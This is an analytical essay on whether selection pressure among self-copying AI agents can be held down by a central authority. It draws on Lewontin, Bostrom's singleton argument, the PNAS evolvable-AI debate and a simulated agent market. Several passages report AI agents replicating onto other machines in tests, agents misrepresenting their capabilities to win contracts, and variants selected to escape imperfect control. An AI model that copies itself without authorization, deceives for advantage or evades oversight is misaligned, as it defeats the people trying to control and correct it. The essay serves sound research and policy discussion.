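# Can a central authority hold down selection pressure among self-copying AI agents?

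## What does it mean to hold down selection among copying AI agents?

Natural selection is the process by which types that leave more copies than others become more common in a population. Biologists worked out the theory for living things, but little in it depends on cells or genes, so it may also apply to AI agents. These are programs, usually built around a large language model, that pursue a task over many steps by running code and using other software. An agent is a set of files plus some computing power, so its owner can start another copy quickly, and some agents may be able to copy themselves. If the copies differ, and some kinds leave more copies than others, the mix of agents will shift toward the kinds that spread best, which may not be the kinds anyone wanted.

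Holding selection down means slowing or stopping that shift. Whether a regulator, a state or an international agency could do this on purpose depends partly on institutions, but the question starts with some fairly simple arithmetic.

### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals vary, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who also leave many. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so the principles apply to cultural inheritance as well as genetic.

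The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the heredity condition is slightly too strong. Suppose tall people have more children than short people in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many children its members have. So only the trait has to be heritable, not fitness. Godfrey-Smith also drops the requirement, included in some textbooks, that variation be random. That matters for software because developers mostly change agents on purpose.

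*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists what could meet these conditions in AI agents. The things a copy can inherit include prompts (the standing instructions an agent runs under), memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-ons that alter a model's behaviour). Variation comes from rewriting a prompt, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or merging two models into one. Differences in fitness come from benchmarks, user engagement, market performance or survival. Selection doesn't require an agent that can copy itself. A company that retires its weaker customer-service agent and starts five hundred more of the better one has completed a round of selection by hand. Whether agents in use today meet the conditions to any serious degree is a separate, empirical question.

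Selection also doesn't require an agent to want to reproduce. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in a flask with more nutrient broth than they can use. They aren't competing for anything, but if one divides faster, its share of the population grows.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same finding with language models. Each run began with 20 agents that used the same Claude model, made by Anthropic, and differed only in their prompts. The agents answered arithmetic problems for pay. When one went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced it. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for each token (a word or piece of a word) of output, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as prompts like "You are a silent calculator" took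 over. Nobody told the agents how the market worked, and they had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have schemed to produce either result. But the experimenters designed the loop to satisfy Lewontin's conditions, so the results don't show how often those conditions hold outside a laboratory.

### A model with two types

Suppose a population holds two types of agent, A and B, and copies are exact. In each round, an A agent leaves on average $w_A$ agents (counting itself, if it is still running) and a B agent leaves $w_B$. These averages are the fitnesses of the two types. The word implies no merit. Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by $w_A/w_B$, so after $t$ rounds

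$$\frac{A_t}{B_t} = \frac{A_0}{B_0}\left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^t.$$

Biologists use this formula. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* applies it to two strains of a bacterium that lives inside insect cells, and calculates their relative fitness from the slope of the log of their ratio over time.

If A leaves 1.10 copies per round and B leaves 1.05, each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. Even if A starts at one for every thousand Bs, this small advantage lets it catch up after about 148 rounds. B's numbers also grow more than a thousandfold in that time, but A's grow faster.

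The shift is also hard to notice early. A makes up about 1% of the population after 50 rounds and still less than 10% after 100, but over 90% by round 200. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) presents the classical result behind this pattern, first proved by the statistician Ronald Fisher. If copies are exact, average fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. When nearly all agents are B, there is little variance, so average fitness barely changes. Change is fastest when the two types are about equally common, and it stops when only the fittest type is left.

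If an authority halved A's advantage, so that A left 1.075 copies against B's 1.05, A would need about 294 rounds to draw level. At 1.06 against 1.05, it would need about 729. Weaker selection slows the shift toward A, sometimes by a lot, but A still ends up with nearly the whole population unless the two have equal fitness.

A population changes by chance even when all its agents are equally fit. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition without payments, in which they removed two random agents each round and replaced them with reworded copies of other random agents. After 25 rounds, chance had eliminated all but an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages (groups of agents with a common ancestor). This would happen far more slowly in a population of millions.

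### Four things an authority could act on

The model leaves an authority four things to work with: how fast copying goes, how many variants arise, how much of a variant's character its copies inherit, and how large the differences in fitness are. Plant breeders have an equation with nearly the same four quantities in it, though they want to speed things up. As *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* gives it, the gain in a trait per unit of time is

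$$\frac{\Delta\mu}{t} = \frac{h^2 \, i \, \sigma_p}{t},$$

where $h^2$ is the heritability of the trait, $i$ measures how picky the breeder is, $\sigma_p$ is the spread of the trait in the population and $t$ is the length of a breeding cycle. Halving any of the quantities on top halves the gain per year, and so does doubling the cycle. An authority that wanted to hold selection down would be running the breeder's programme in reverse.

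Slowing every agent's copying equally doesn't change the 148 rounds A needs to catch B, but those rounds take longer. With a round every hour, A catches B in about six days; with a round every day, it takes about five months. But the slowing has to be equal. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* defines the strength of selection between two types as the difference between their growth rates per unit of time, so copying speed is a component of fitness. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual of both types splits into exactly two, but one type splits every day and the other every two days. The first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day, so the first takes over.

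A control that slows some copiers more than others can create selection where there was none. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which strands of RNA copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. An ordinary strand and a mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took only 2.0. The chemical slowed both strands but gave the more resistant mutant a large advantage.

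Cutting off the supply of variants, so that A never arises, prevents selection as completely as equal fitness does, because there is nothing to select. Making A rarer only delays it, and by less than one might expect. If A starts at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it draws level after about 297 rounds. A thousandfold cut in the number of variants causes about the same delay as halving the fitness gap, because growth by a constant factor quickly makes up the difference.

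Inheritance looks like a more promising target, at least in theory. The authority (or the firm that runs the agents) could reset some randomly chosen agents to a standard version each round, erasing the prompts and memories they had picked up. If B is the standard version, resetting one agent in 22 is enough to cancel A's advantage, because reducing 1.10 by about 4.5% gives 1.05. But the required fraction grows with the advantage. A variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals would persist unless the resets covered half of its copies every round.

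The remaining option is to act on the fitness differences themselves. The authority could cut A's copies by the same 4.5% and leave B's alone, but then it has to be able to tell A from B. It could instead hold every agent to the same number of copies. That doesn't require telling them apart, but it also stops the agents that everybody likes from spreading.

Humans can't control all four of these equally. In Harris's model, AIs design their own successors, and humans decide only how much computing power each design gets. Humans therefore set each design's fitness but don't choose which designs arise, and a successor may have almost nothing in common with its parent. Fisher's result no longer holds in this model. Average fitness can fall, because what the parents design may matter more than which parents do well.

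### Weakening selection and redirecting it

So far, "holding down" selection has meant making fitness differences smaller. An authority could also leave the differences as large as they are and tie them to a trait it likes, as dog breeders do. I'd call the first weakening selection and the second redirecting it. They are easy to confuse because both may involve the same licence or test.

The market experiment shows the difference between weakening selection and redirecting it. Final accuracy was 67% when agents were removed at random, which involved no selection, and 94% in the market that fined wrong answers, which selected strongly for something useful. An authority that only weakens selection therefore gives up some improvement that selection would have delivered. Redirecting selection is also difficult because traits are linked, so an authority that rewards one trait may get another along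 with it. The market that charged for tokens neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between how much they wrote and how well they calculated was 0.82. An authority also can't reward what it can't observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding of AI can go wrong, since tests examine behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

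Redirecting selection requires someone who can choose which agents get copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, centered an earlier 2026 paper on evolvable AI on this point; The Living Library reprints its abstract. In their breeder scenario, humans decide which AI systems to copy and by what criteria. In their ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread in an open environment without humans making that decision. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks the dangerous scenario is further off than they do, makes much the same distinction between domestication and blind evolution in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

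The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but who or what sets $w_A$ and $w_B$ differs. Many cases fall between the two. In a market where thousands of firms each pick their own agents, for example, people select every copy without anyone choosing the overall mix.

### Levels of selection, and authority over them

Lewontin's principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, including cells, organisms and whole populations. Each of these is a level of selection, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin mentions a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that crowds out its normal counterpart inside the mould. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, but selection among moulds works against it because a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Cancer cells similarly outgrow their neighbours and ruin the body they live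 in. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, notes that selection can act at two levels at once when formerly free-living units join into a larger whole.

With AI, the levels of selection might be agents, the firms that run them, and the states that host the firms. An agent that persuades its owner to run ever more copies outcompetes other agents, but may bankrupt the owner. Competition among firms can also undo restraint among agents, because a firm that tightly restricts its agents might lose customers to one that doesn't.

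A central authority here means a body that can set and enforce rules on replication for all agents within its reach. A national regulator can be a central authority over the agents in its own country and still be one competitor among many at the level of states. The limiting case is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom thought a singleton could reshape the fitness function of a whole population, which is one argument for having one.

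Evidence on how this kind of control works out comes largely from outside computing. Bodies are the closest match, because cells copy themselves, mutate and pass on their mutations, and most bodies keep them in check for decades. In fisheries, a human regulator faces competitors who would each gain by catching more and who can cheat. Industries show what happens when a government softens competition among firms. Firms' successful practices spread by growth and imitation, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues, following a long tradition in economics, treat markets as an evolutionary process.

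None of the three is much like software. The body's controls were shaped by selection among bodies over a very long time, and no regulator has a comparable history. Fishing boats don't reproduce, and firms copy one another slowly and badly, whereas a program can copy itself exactly and cross a border in seconds. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that evolving AI could pass on what it learned during its lifetime and improve by design, without waiting for helpful random mutations. Regulators do have one advantage, because every copy needs a physical machine to run on and, as Harris observes, humans control those machines for now.

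## Are AI agents evolving in this sense today?

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether it describes any existing AI system. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition was already putting AI systems through natural selection. Boudry thinks today's AI is more like livestock than wildlife. For some time, both sides had little evidence beyond analogies. Experiments from 2026 answer part of the question but leave a large part open.

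### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which usually produces selfish creatures, so the most successful AIs will be selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich say he supports the claim about selection by checking AI systems against Lewontin's conditions: there are many AI systems, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy some features more than others.

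"Selfish" here has its biological sense of any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, intended or not. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Armies are under the same pressure. After some months without a visible mistake, the people overseeing the agents stop checking them, because checking costs money. The share of lawless agents grows even though nobody in this scenario wants them. Hendrycks also expected it to grow quickly, since a new generation of software can take minutes. He allowed that enough coordination between companies and countries could prevent this.

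In the same year, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who warned of an AI catastrophe had not put their case into a formal model that others could test. That is a fair complaint about this argument. Hendrycks does bring in the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait changes under selection. But getting a number from that equation requires knowing how strongly the trait affects the number of copies, and he had no such measurements for AI agents. If lawless agents earn a little more but their owners then pay a few large fines, lawlessness might give them no advantage, or even a disadvantage. Harris's 2026 model of self-designing AIs is formal enough, but a model alone can't provide those measurements.

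### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think much follows from this, because the conditions are minimal and populations can satisfy them to very different degrees. They use a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and judge AI development to be a marginal case on many of them. Engineers replace whole designs at once instead of making small changes. Companies take ideas from their competitors, so lines of descent mix. Above all, people with some understanding of the system decide what to change and what to keep.

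The tangled descent makes the previous section's two-type model a worse fit, since that model assumes exact copies. The large leaps don't affect the fit much, because a type that leaves more copies grows its share however it arose.

Human choice matters for a different reason: it affects what selection favours. An article at Human Progress treats control over reproduction as the test of domestication. Breeders don't let dogs that attack people have puppies, so dogs are mostly safe. The exceptions are breeds such as pit bulls, which people selected for aggression towards other animals. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is currently more like dogs, because companies, customers and regulators all want obedient and helpful systems. In their view, intense competition among breeders doesn't by itself make dogs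 aggressive. They do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

This seems like a good reply to the claim that selection must produce selfishness, but it doesn't rebut the claim that selection is happening, since breeding is selection too. It also holds only if breeders can see the traits they care about and care about the right ones.

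### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends, according to the abstract at The Living Library. They want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry responded in a long essay and then in a shorter letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", which the journal printed in July with a short reply from all three.

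Much of the dispute concerns borderline cases, several of which Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. In Tierra, small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races have emerged there without anyone selecting for them, though only inside a sealed environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result on programming problems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that techniques like this are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that humans chose the programming problems and that none of these agents reproduces on its own. He is right that humans set the criteria here, but the Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

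The paper also rejects the comparison with livestock. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which had little effect on whether farmers could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and human control has always depended on humans having more of that ability. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs are now far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. The chess example may not carry over to agents, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent with a web browser and a cloud computing account can do much more.

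They also disagree about what it means that nobody is in charge. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), alter it and pass it on. The paper argues that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because some of these people will select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters, whatever the original developer wanted. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan and it was still domestication, and that a variety of breeders with different tastes should make it less likely that one nasty type takes over everywhere. That argument works for dogs, which people want for all sorts of things, but less well for AI agents, because nearly everyone who runs them wants them to be cheap.

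The reply in PNAS repeats the point that tests examine only behaviour and can miss rare failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, says that this was true of all breeding until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing about genes. That is true, but a flaw that gets past a company's tests is present in every copy of the model, whereas a badly bred dog is a single animal.

Müller and colleagues argue that an AI able to deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire other abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text by people who do. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions either, but its genes spread when the trick works. By contrast, he says, a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

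This is a claim about fitness, so it could be true in some places and false in others. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Zonghao Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent what they could do, which won them more contracts. There was no selection among agents in that experiment, but if a company had kept and copied the agents with the most contracts, deception would have raised fitness in the sense that Boudry says is missing.

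Two of the remaining points are about what to do under uncertainty more than whether AI is evolving. The original paper asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, which AI lacks. The authors accept this and say they meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated them better. They also invoke the precautionary principle and want policy to be based on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry responds that precaution can also do harm, and says that suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine killed people.

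The papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, expects some to escape eventually, and accepts that efforts to wipe them out would favour the ones hardest to kill. The open disagreement is about how soon this will happen. The evidence offered that it will be soon consists of tests in which AI systems copied themselves.

### An evolving market

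The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues bears on what happens when people do control the copying but don't look closely at what they are copying. It had three conditions, with 10 runs each. In every round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, two multiplications of five-digit numbers and a subtraction. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The parent of each replacement was picked at random from the five most profitable survivors. The instruction for rewording the parent's prompt was to vary it, with no mention of accuracy, cost or money.

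In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The average agent was right 37% of the time at the start and 94% by the end. In the token market, a wrong answer cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The average agent began at 309 tokens, which would bankrupt it in its fifth round. By the last round, the average had fallen to 160 tokens. The average agent was still losing money, so the population had probably not finished changing.

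This took surprisingly little turnover. The accuracy runs involved 386 agents, including the 200 present at the start, so there were only about 19 replacements per run in a population of 20. The token runs averaged about 49. Selection was more severe in the token market, where in 8 of 10 runs all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. Runs in the accuracy market ended with an average of 5.1 founding lineages.

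The neutral condition, with random removals and no money, is meant to show what rewording does without selection. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and output from 310 tokens to 383. With only ten runs, these increases could be chance (p = 0.117 for accuracy, after correction for the number of tests). They could also have occurred because a language model asked to vary a short prompt tends to add helpful instructions. In that case, about half of the improvement in the accuracy market might have happened without selection. The final accuracy gap between that market (94%) and the neutral runs (67%) is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.041). The increase in output in that market, to 443 tokens, is not distinguishable from the increase in the neutral runs.

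The fall in accuracy to 10% in the token market is much better evidence, because rewording alone, if it had any effect, raised accuracy. So the experiment gives good support to the claim that selection among AI agents can worsen a trait nobody is selecting on, and weaker support to the claim that selection made agents more accurate.

An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, as described by Pilgrim and colleagues, lacked this control. Agents played a game about giving to others for ten generations, with the top half surviving each time. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o, and didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. Without a neutral condition, we can't tell how much of this came from selection and how much from each model's tendencies when writing new strategies.

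The market experiment gives some support to both sides of the PNAS dispute. It was domestication by Boudry's definition, because people wrote the payment rules and those rules determined which agents got copied. It also went badly, even though the agents weren't selfish, deceptive or even aware of the rules. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such markets are. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems have some charge or limit on tokens. Customers would stop using a silent calculator if they could check its answers, as they can with software that either runs or doesn't, but they might keep using it if they couldn't check or didn't bother.

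All the agents ran on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and never traded or communicated with each other. The researchers also adjusted the settings in a pilot run. No condition both charged for tokens and fined errors, although many real customers in effect do both.

### Can models copy themselves?

In the market, the experimenters did all the copying. How much of the copying AI systems can do alone has changed quickly. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a benchmark called RepliBench, which breaks autonomous replication into 20 families of tasks. None of the seven leading models it tested could do every part. In 15 of the families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely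 at the identity checks that financial firms use.

In a 2025 test of 32 AI systems, 11 made a working, separate copy of themselves when researchers asked them to without explaining how. In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported a harder test, in which agents had to spread to other machines. According to Live in the Future, a website critical of AI companies' safety commitments, an Anthropic model succeeded 81% of the time. The target machines had weak security by design and enough computing power to run a model. Müller and colleagues cite tests like these as evidence that the threat is close, and call the copying unauthorized. The agents had no authorization from the target machines, but they were following the experimenters' orders to replicate.

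The most recent test, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), examined whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, which would leave no central place to shut them off. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle in a closed network of eight simulated devices, and that it reached all eight in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

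Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, said that the experiments showed no self-replication and that the setup was built to succeed. Zhou and Freeman had themselves said that the simulated devices were unprotected, which makes the result an upper limit on what would happen in reality. The more serious problem is that GLM-5.2 was installing copies of a smaller model rather than of itself. The Dispute Index explains that the simulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) gives the size of the model that spread as 8 billion parameters. If that smaller model can't do the installing, it can't keep spreading once GLM-5.2 is gone.

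In a separate part of the project, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap television boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a thousand-token reply would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on such devices might take days to double in number. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay".

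Agents that can copy themselves also may not do so unless instructed. During tests in 2026, three Anthropic models reached real computer systems through a configuration error, and InfoQ (2026) reports that they did not try to copy themselves out. Unlike the agents in the replication tests, they had no instruction to do so.

### Copying is not yet evolution

A program can spread widely without evolving. Boudry and Friederich give the example of computer viruses, most of which reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutations, so selection soon has nothing left to act on. A self-copying AI that made perfect copies would not evolve either, because its copies would lack the inherited differences that selection needs.

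One result from the Anthropic test comes close to supplying such differences. Wallstreetcn reports that when each generation passed its notes on fixing errors to the next, the success rate for getting the model running rose from 45% to as much as 84%. The notes are an inherited trait, acquired during a copy's lifetime, that directly improves copying. Suppose one lineage has the good notes, another has none, and every running copy makes one attempt per round. Counting the original, each copy would leave 1.84 copies per round in the lineage with notes and 1.45 in the other. The lineage with notes would grow from one in a thousand copies to half of them in 29 rounds, compared with 148 in the previous section's example. This calculation is hypothetical, because the reported result shows that notes help but not that lineages with different notes competed.

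It also makes one of Boudry's estimates look less reliable. He says a desire for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to arise. If a generation took three days, a thousand of them would take about eight years, which would leave plenty of time to respond. But agents that write useful notes for their successors don't depend on blind mutations, and in the token market a very large change took only 25 rounds. That change was to a prompt, though, and a shorter prompt is much simpler than a drive to survive.

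### Which conditions hold, and where

As of late 2026, AI agents meet all of Lewontin's conditions in at least one setting, their own development. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine generate variants, test them and build on the ones that do well. This is artificial selection, and it is fairly easy to stop because someone is running it on purpose.

Commercial use probably meets these conditions as well. Companies run many copies of agents that differ in their prompts, tools and memories, make new agents out of old ones, and drop those that cost too much or do badly. But nobody has published a measurement of how strong this selection is, which kinds of agent are spreading through the economy, or how much of their success comes from traits that a copy would inherit. A popular agent may be spreading because its maker has a good sales team. Thousands of firms do the selecting, so this is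 the setting where Boudry's many breeders and the paper's ecology are hardest to tell apart. If selection is already doing harm anywhere, it is most likely here, and it would look like the silent calculators rather than an escape.

Some agents now also revise themselves as they work. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent improves its own prompt, memory and skills during a single long run. These changes supply variation, and they last. There is no selection among agents while there is only one, but there would be if its owner started ten copies from the improved version and later kept the best two.

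Nobody has shown that the ecosystem scenario exists outside sealed simulations such as Tierra. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, who are more worried about it than most, still placed it in the future. AI agents have become much better at copying themselves since RepliBench, and copies of language model agents can carry inherited differences. But nobody has observed a population that sustains itself on machines whose owners haven't agreed to host it, and in which some variants leave more copies than others. It would be better to know the growth rate of such a population before it appeared, but tests so far have measured whether a model can copy itself, not how many copies each variant would leave.

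## Why might it take a central authority?

If selection among AI agents began to favour something harmful, people who disliked the result could stop running those agents, but others would carry on and their agents would spread. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued from this worry that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central control of AI replication for a different reason. Others think that many separate choices by buyers, developers and ordinary users could hold down selection pressure without a central authority.

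### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom was writing mostly about what people might turn into. In one of his scenarios, people scan their brains and run them as software, which can copy itself almost instantly. To save money, these "uploads" buy in arithmetic, then language, then decision-making from specialist modules, until perhaps nobody conscious is left. In another, everyone stays conscious but works without a break, because those who stop for music or friends leave fewer copies. The argument also works for other traits that people value but that cost an agent copies, such as honesty in an AI agent. It has six premises:

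1. Left alone, selection will favour agents that lack what we value.
2. Nobody can stop all such agents from arising.
3. The only other remedy is to change the fitness function (what determines how many copies each type leaves) so that the agents we value can persist.
4. Changing it costs productivity, because it holds back the most productive types.
5. A country or other local power that accepts this cost falls behind rivals that don't, so selection returns at a higher level.
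6. A singleton has no rivals, so it can afford the cost.

It follows that only a singleton could control evolution for long. This conclusion is conditional, because Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve the first premise.

On the second premise, he grants that encryption and error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate copying mistakes. But new traits also come from learning, upgrades and combining modules in new ways. Stopping those would require a society in which nobody may experiment. It would also come too late if, as he assumes, the starting population already included people who would happily copy themselves and give up leisure. The premise is even easier to accept for AI agents, because their owners rewrite them all the time.

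The third premise leaves open which means to use. A ban on outsourcing would be simple but wasteful, since outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get something done. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidize the agents we value, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the largest gains. He would ban only the most dangerous types outright. These measures would redirect selection more than weaken it.

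He also asks why people who value such agents wouldn't just pay for them, and he offers three reasons. Powerful agents of the other sort might rob them or lobby for unfair laws. Values may drift over the generations. And a million people might all want such agents to exist in the distant future, yet each might leave the others to pay.

### Where the weight falls

The argument depends most on the fourth and fifth premises, and neither holds in every case. Bostrom's examples assume that steering evolution is expensive, but some bad traits also hurt business. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, a charge on output led to agents that were cheap and nearly always wrong. A country that fixed this problem in its own economy would probably get richer. Bostrom allows for this by exempting local policies that maximize total productivity. A national regulator could therefore deal with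 agents that cheat or disappoint their own customers. The argument for a singleton applies to traits that benefit the economy of the country that tolerates them as a whole, such as a willingness to harm foreigners or to run a small risk of a worldwide disaster.

How fast a careful power falls behind depends on growth rates. Suppose two powers start equally rich, and the careful one grows by 4% a year while the other grows by 5%. The careless one would take about 230 years to reach 90% of their combined wealth. If their economies instead ran on self-copying software and could double every month, and caution reduced the careful one's monthly growth factor from 2 to 1.9, the same shift would take less than four years. Bostrom adds that a power that expects to lose may drop its cautious policy before it has lost anything.

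Bostrom distinguishes agents that die out from agents that fall behind but survive as a shrinking share of the total. He doubts that the survivors could protect their property forever. Even if they could, he would regard the outcome as a disaster, because others would have used up most of the universe's resources on things of no value. Someone who mainly wants people to stay safe and free might accept a shrinking share if their property really was secure.

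The singleton could be a stable alliance of leading powers, and it might do very little from day to day. It could leave harmless agents alone even if they lacked all the qualities Bostrom values, and it could permit experiments because it could still step in if one went wrong. But it would have to monitor widely enough to notice bad experiments in time, and hold enough force to overwhelm whoever was behind them. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

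### The demand for complete control

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for absolute control over AI reproduction, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says would have to be centralized and complete. They worry that any imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever helps an agent escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Their argument doesn't depend on rivalry between powers.

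A single leak could matter a great deal. If one escaped agent and its copies doubled in number every three days, there would be about a million of them after 60 days. But incomplete control can still work for a while. Suppose each escaped agent leaves two copies per round and an authority finds and deletes 60% of them. Each agent then leaves 0.8 copies on average, and the population shrinks. If a variant arises that the authority catches only 40% of the time, it leaves 1.2 copies on average and spreads. The case for complete control therefore rests on expecting such a variant to arise before the population dies out. Biology gives some support for this expectation. Boudry notes in Quillette that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

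The idea of centralizing reproduction predates current AI agents. *Robot Evolution* proposed that evolving robots should reproduce only in one or a few centres, which could limit their numbers, test each new robot before release and shut the process down with a kill switch. That makes sense for robots, because they need 3D printers and assembly equipment, but an AI agent needs only a suitable computer, and there are many of those.

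Rana and Singh find the demand for complete control underspecified, because regulators need some way to tell when an AI system has become evolvable enough to justify it. They suggest checking for heredity, variation and selection, and whether the system can start new instances and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. A chatbot with no memory would fail most of these tests, while a company's fleet of self-revising agents might pass all five. Without a threshold between these cases, "complete" control could extend to every program that anyone copies.

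### Many separate breeders

The opposing argument is that dogs are domesticated without a world authority, so AI may not need one either if Boudry and Friederich are right that it is being domesticated in much the same way. If a company's agent deletes customers' files, the customers leave and the company stops copying the agent. Thousands of companies could each respond this way without any agreement among them.

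This answers Bostrom when an agent harms whoever chose it, but it works less well when the agent harms strangers. An agent that floods other people's inboxes with sales pitches may suit its owner. Dog breeding also involves some authority, since courts in many places can order that a dog be killed for attacking people.

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) formally models lineages that decide how many copies of themselves to run. In the model, computing power goes to the lineages that earn the highest return on it. Vallier concludes that "personality engineering", or building agents with the right character, fails under this pressure. He proves that agents can escape any stable arrangement if they may change their goals, the selection rules and the means of replication without restriction. Stable good behaviour therefore requires limits on what they may change.

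That is a reason not to rely on docile characters alone, but it is weaker support for a central manager than it might seem. The theorem shows that agents can escape, not that they soon will, and it doesn't establish who should enforce the limits. Vallier also shows that prices can produce the same allocation of resources as a central planner, so a few fixed rules plus a market would fit the theory quite well.

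### How helpful agents could win without control

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes the most detailed case that good behaviour could survive without control. It models lineages in which each copy can either put all its resources into making more copies or spend some of them on a service to people. In ordinary times, helping puts a lineage at a disadvantage. A richer humanity might support more AI, but this doesn't offset the disadvantage, because every lineage would share the benefit, including those that never helped.

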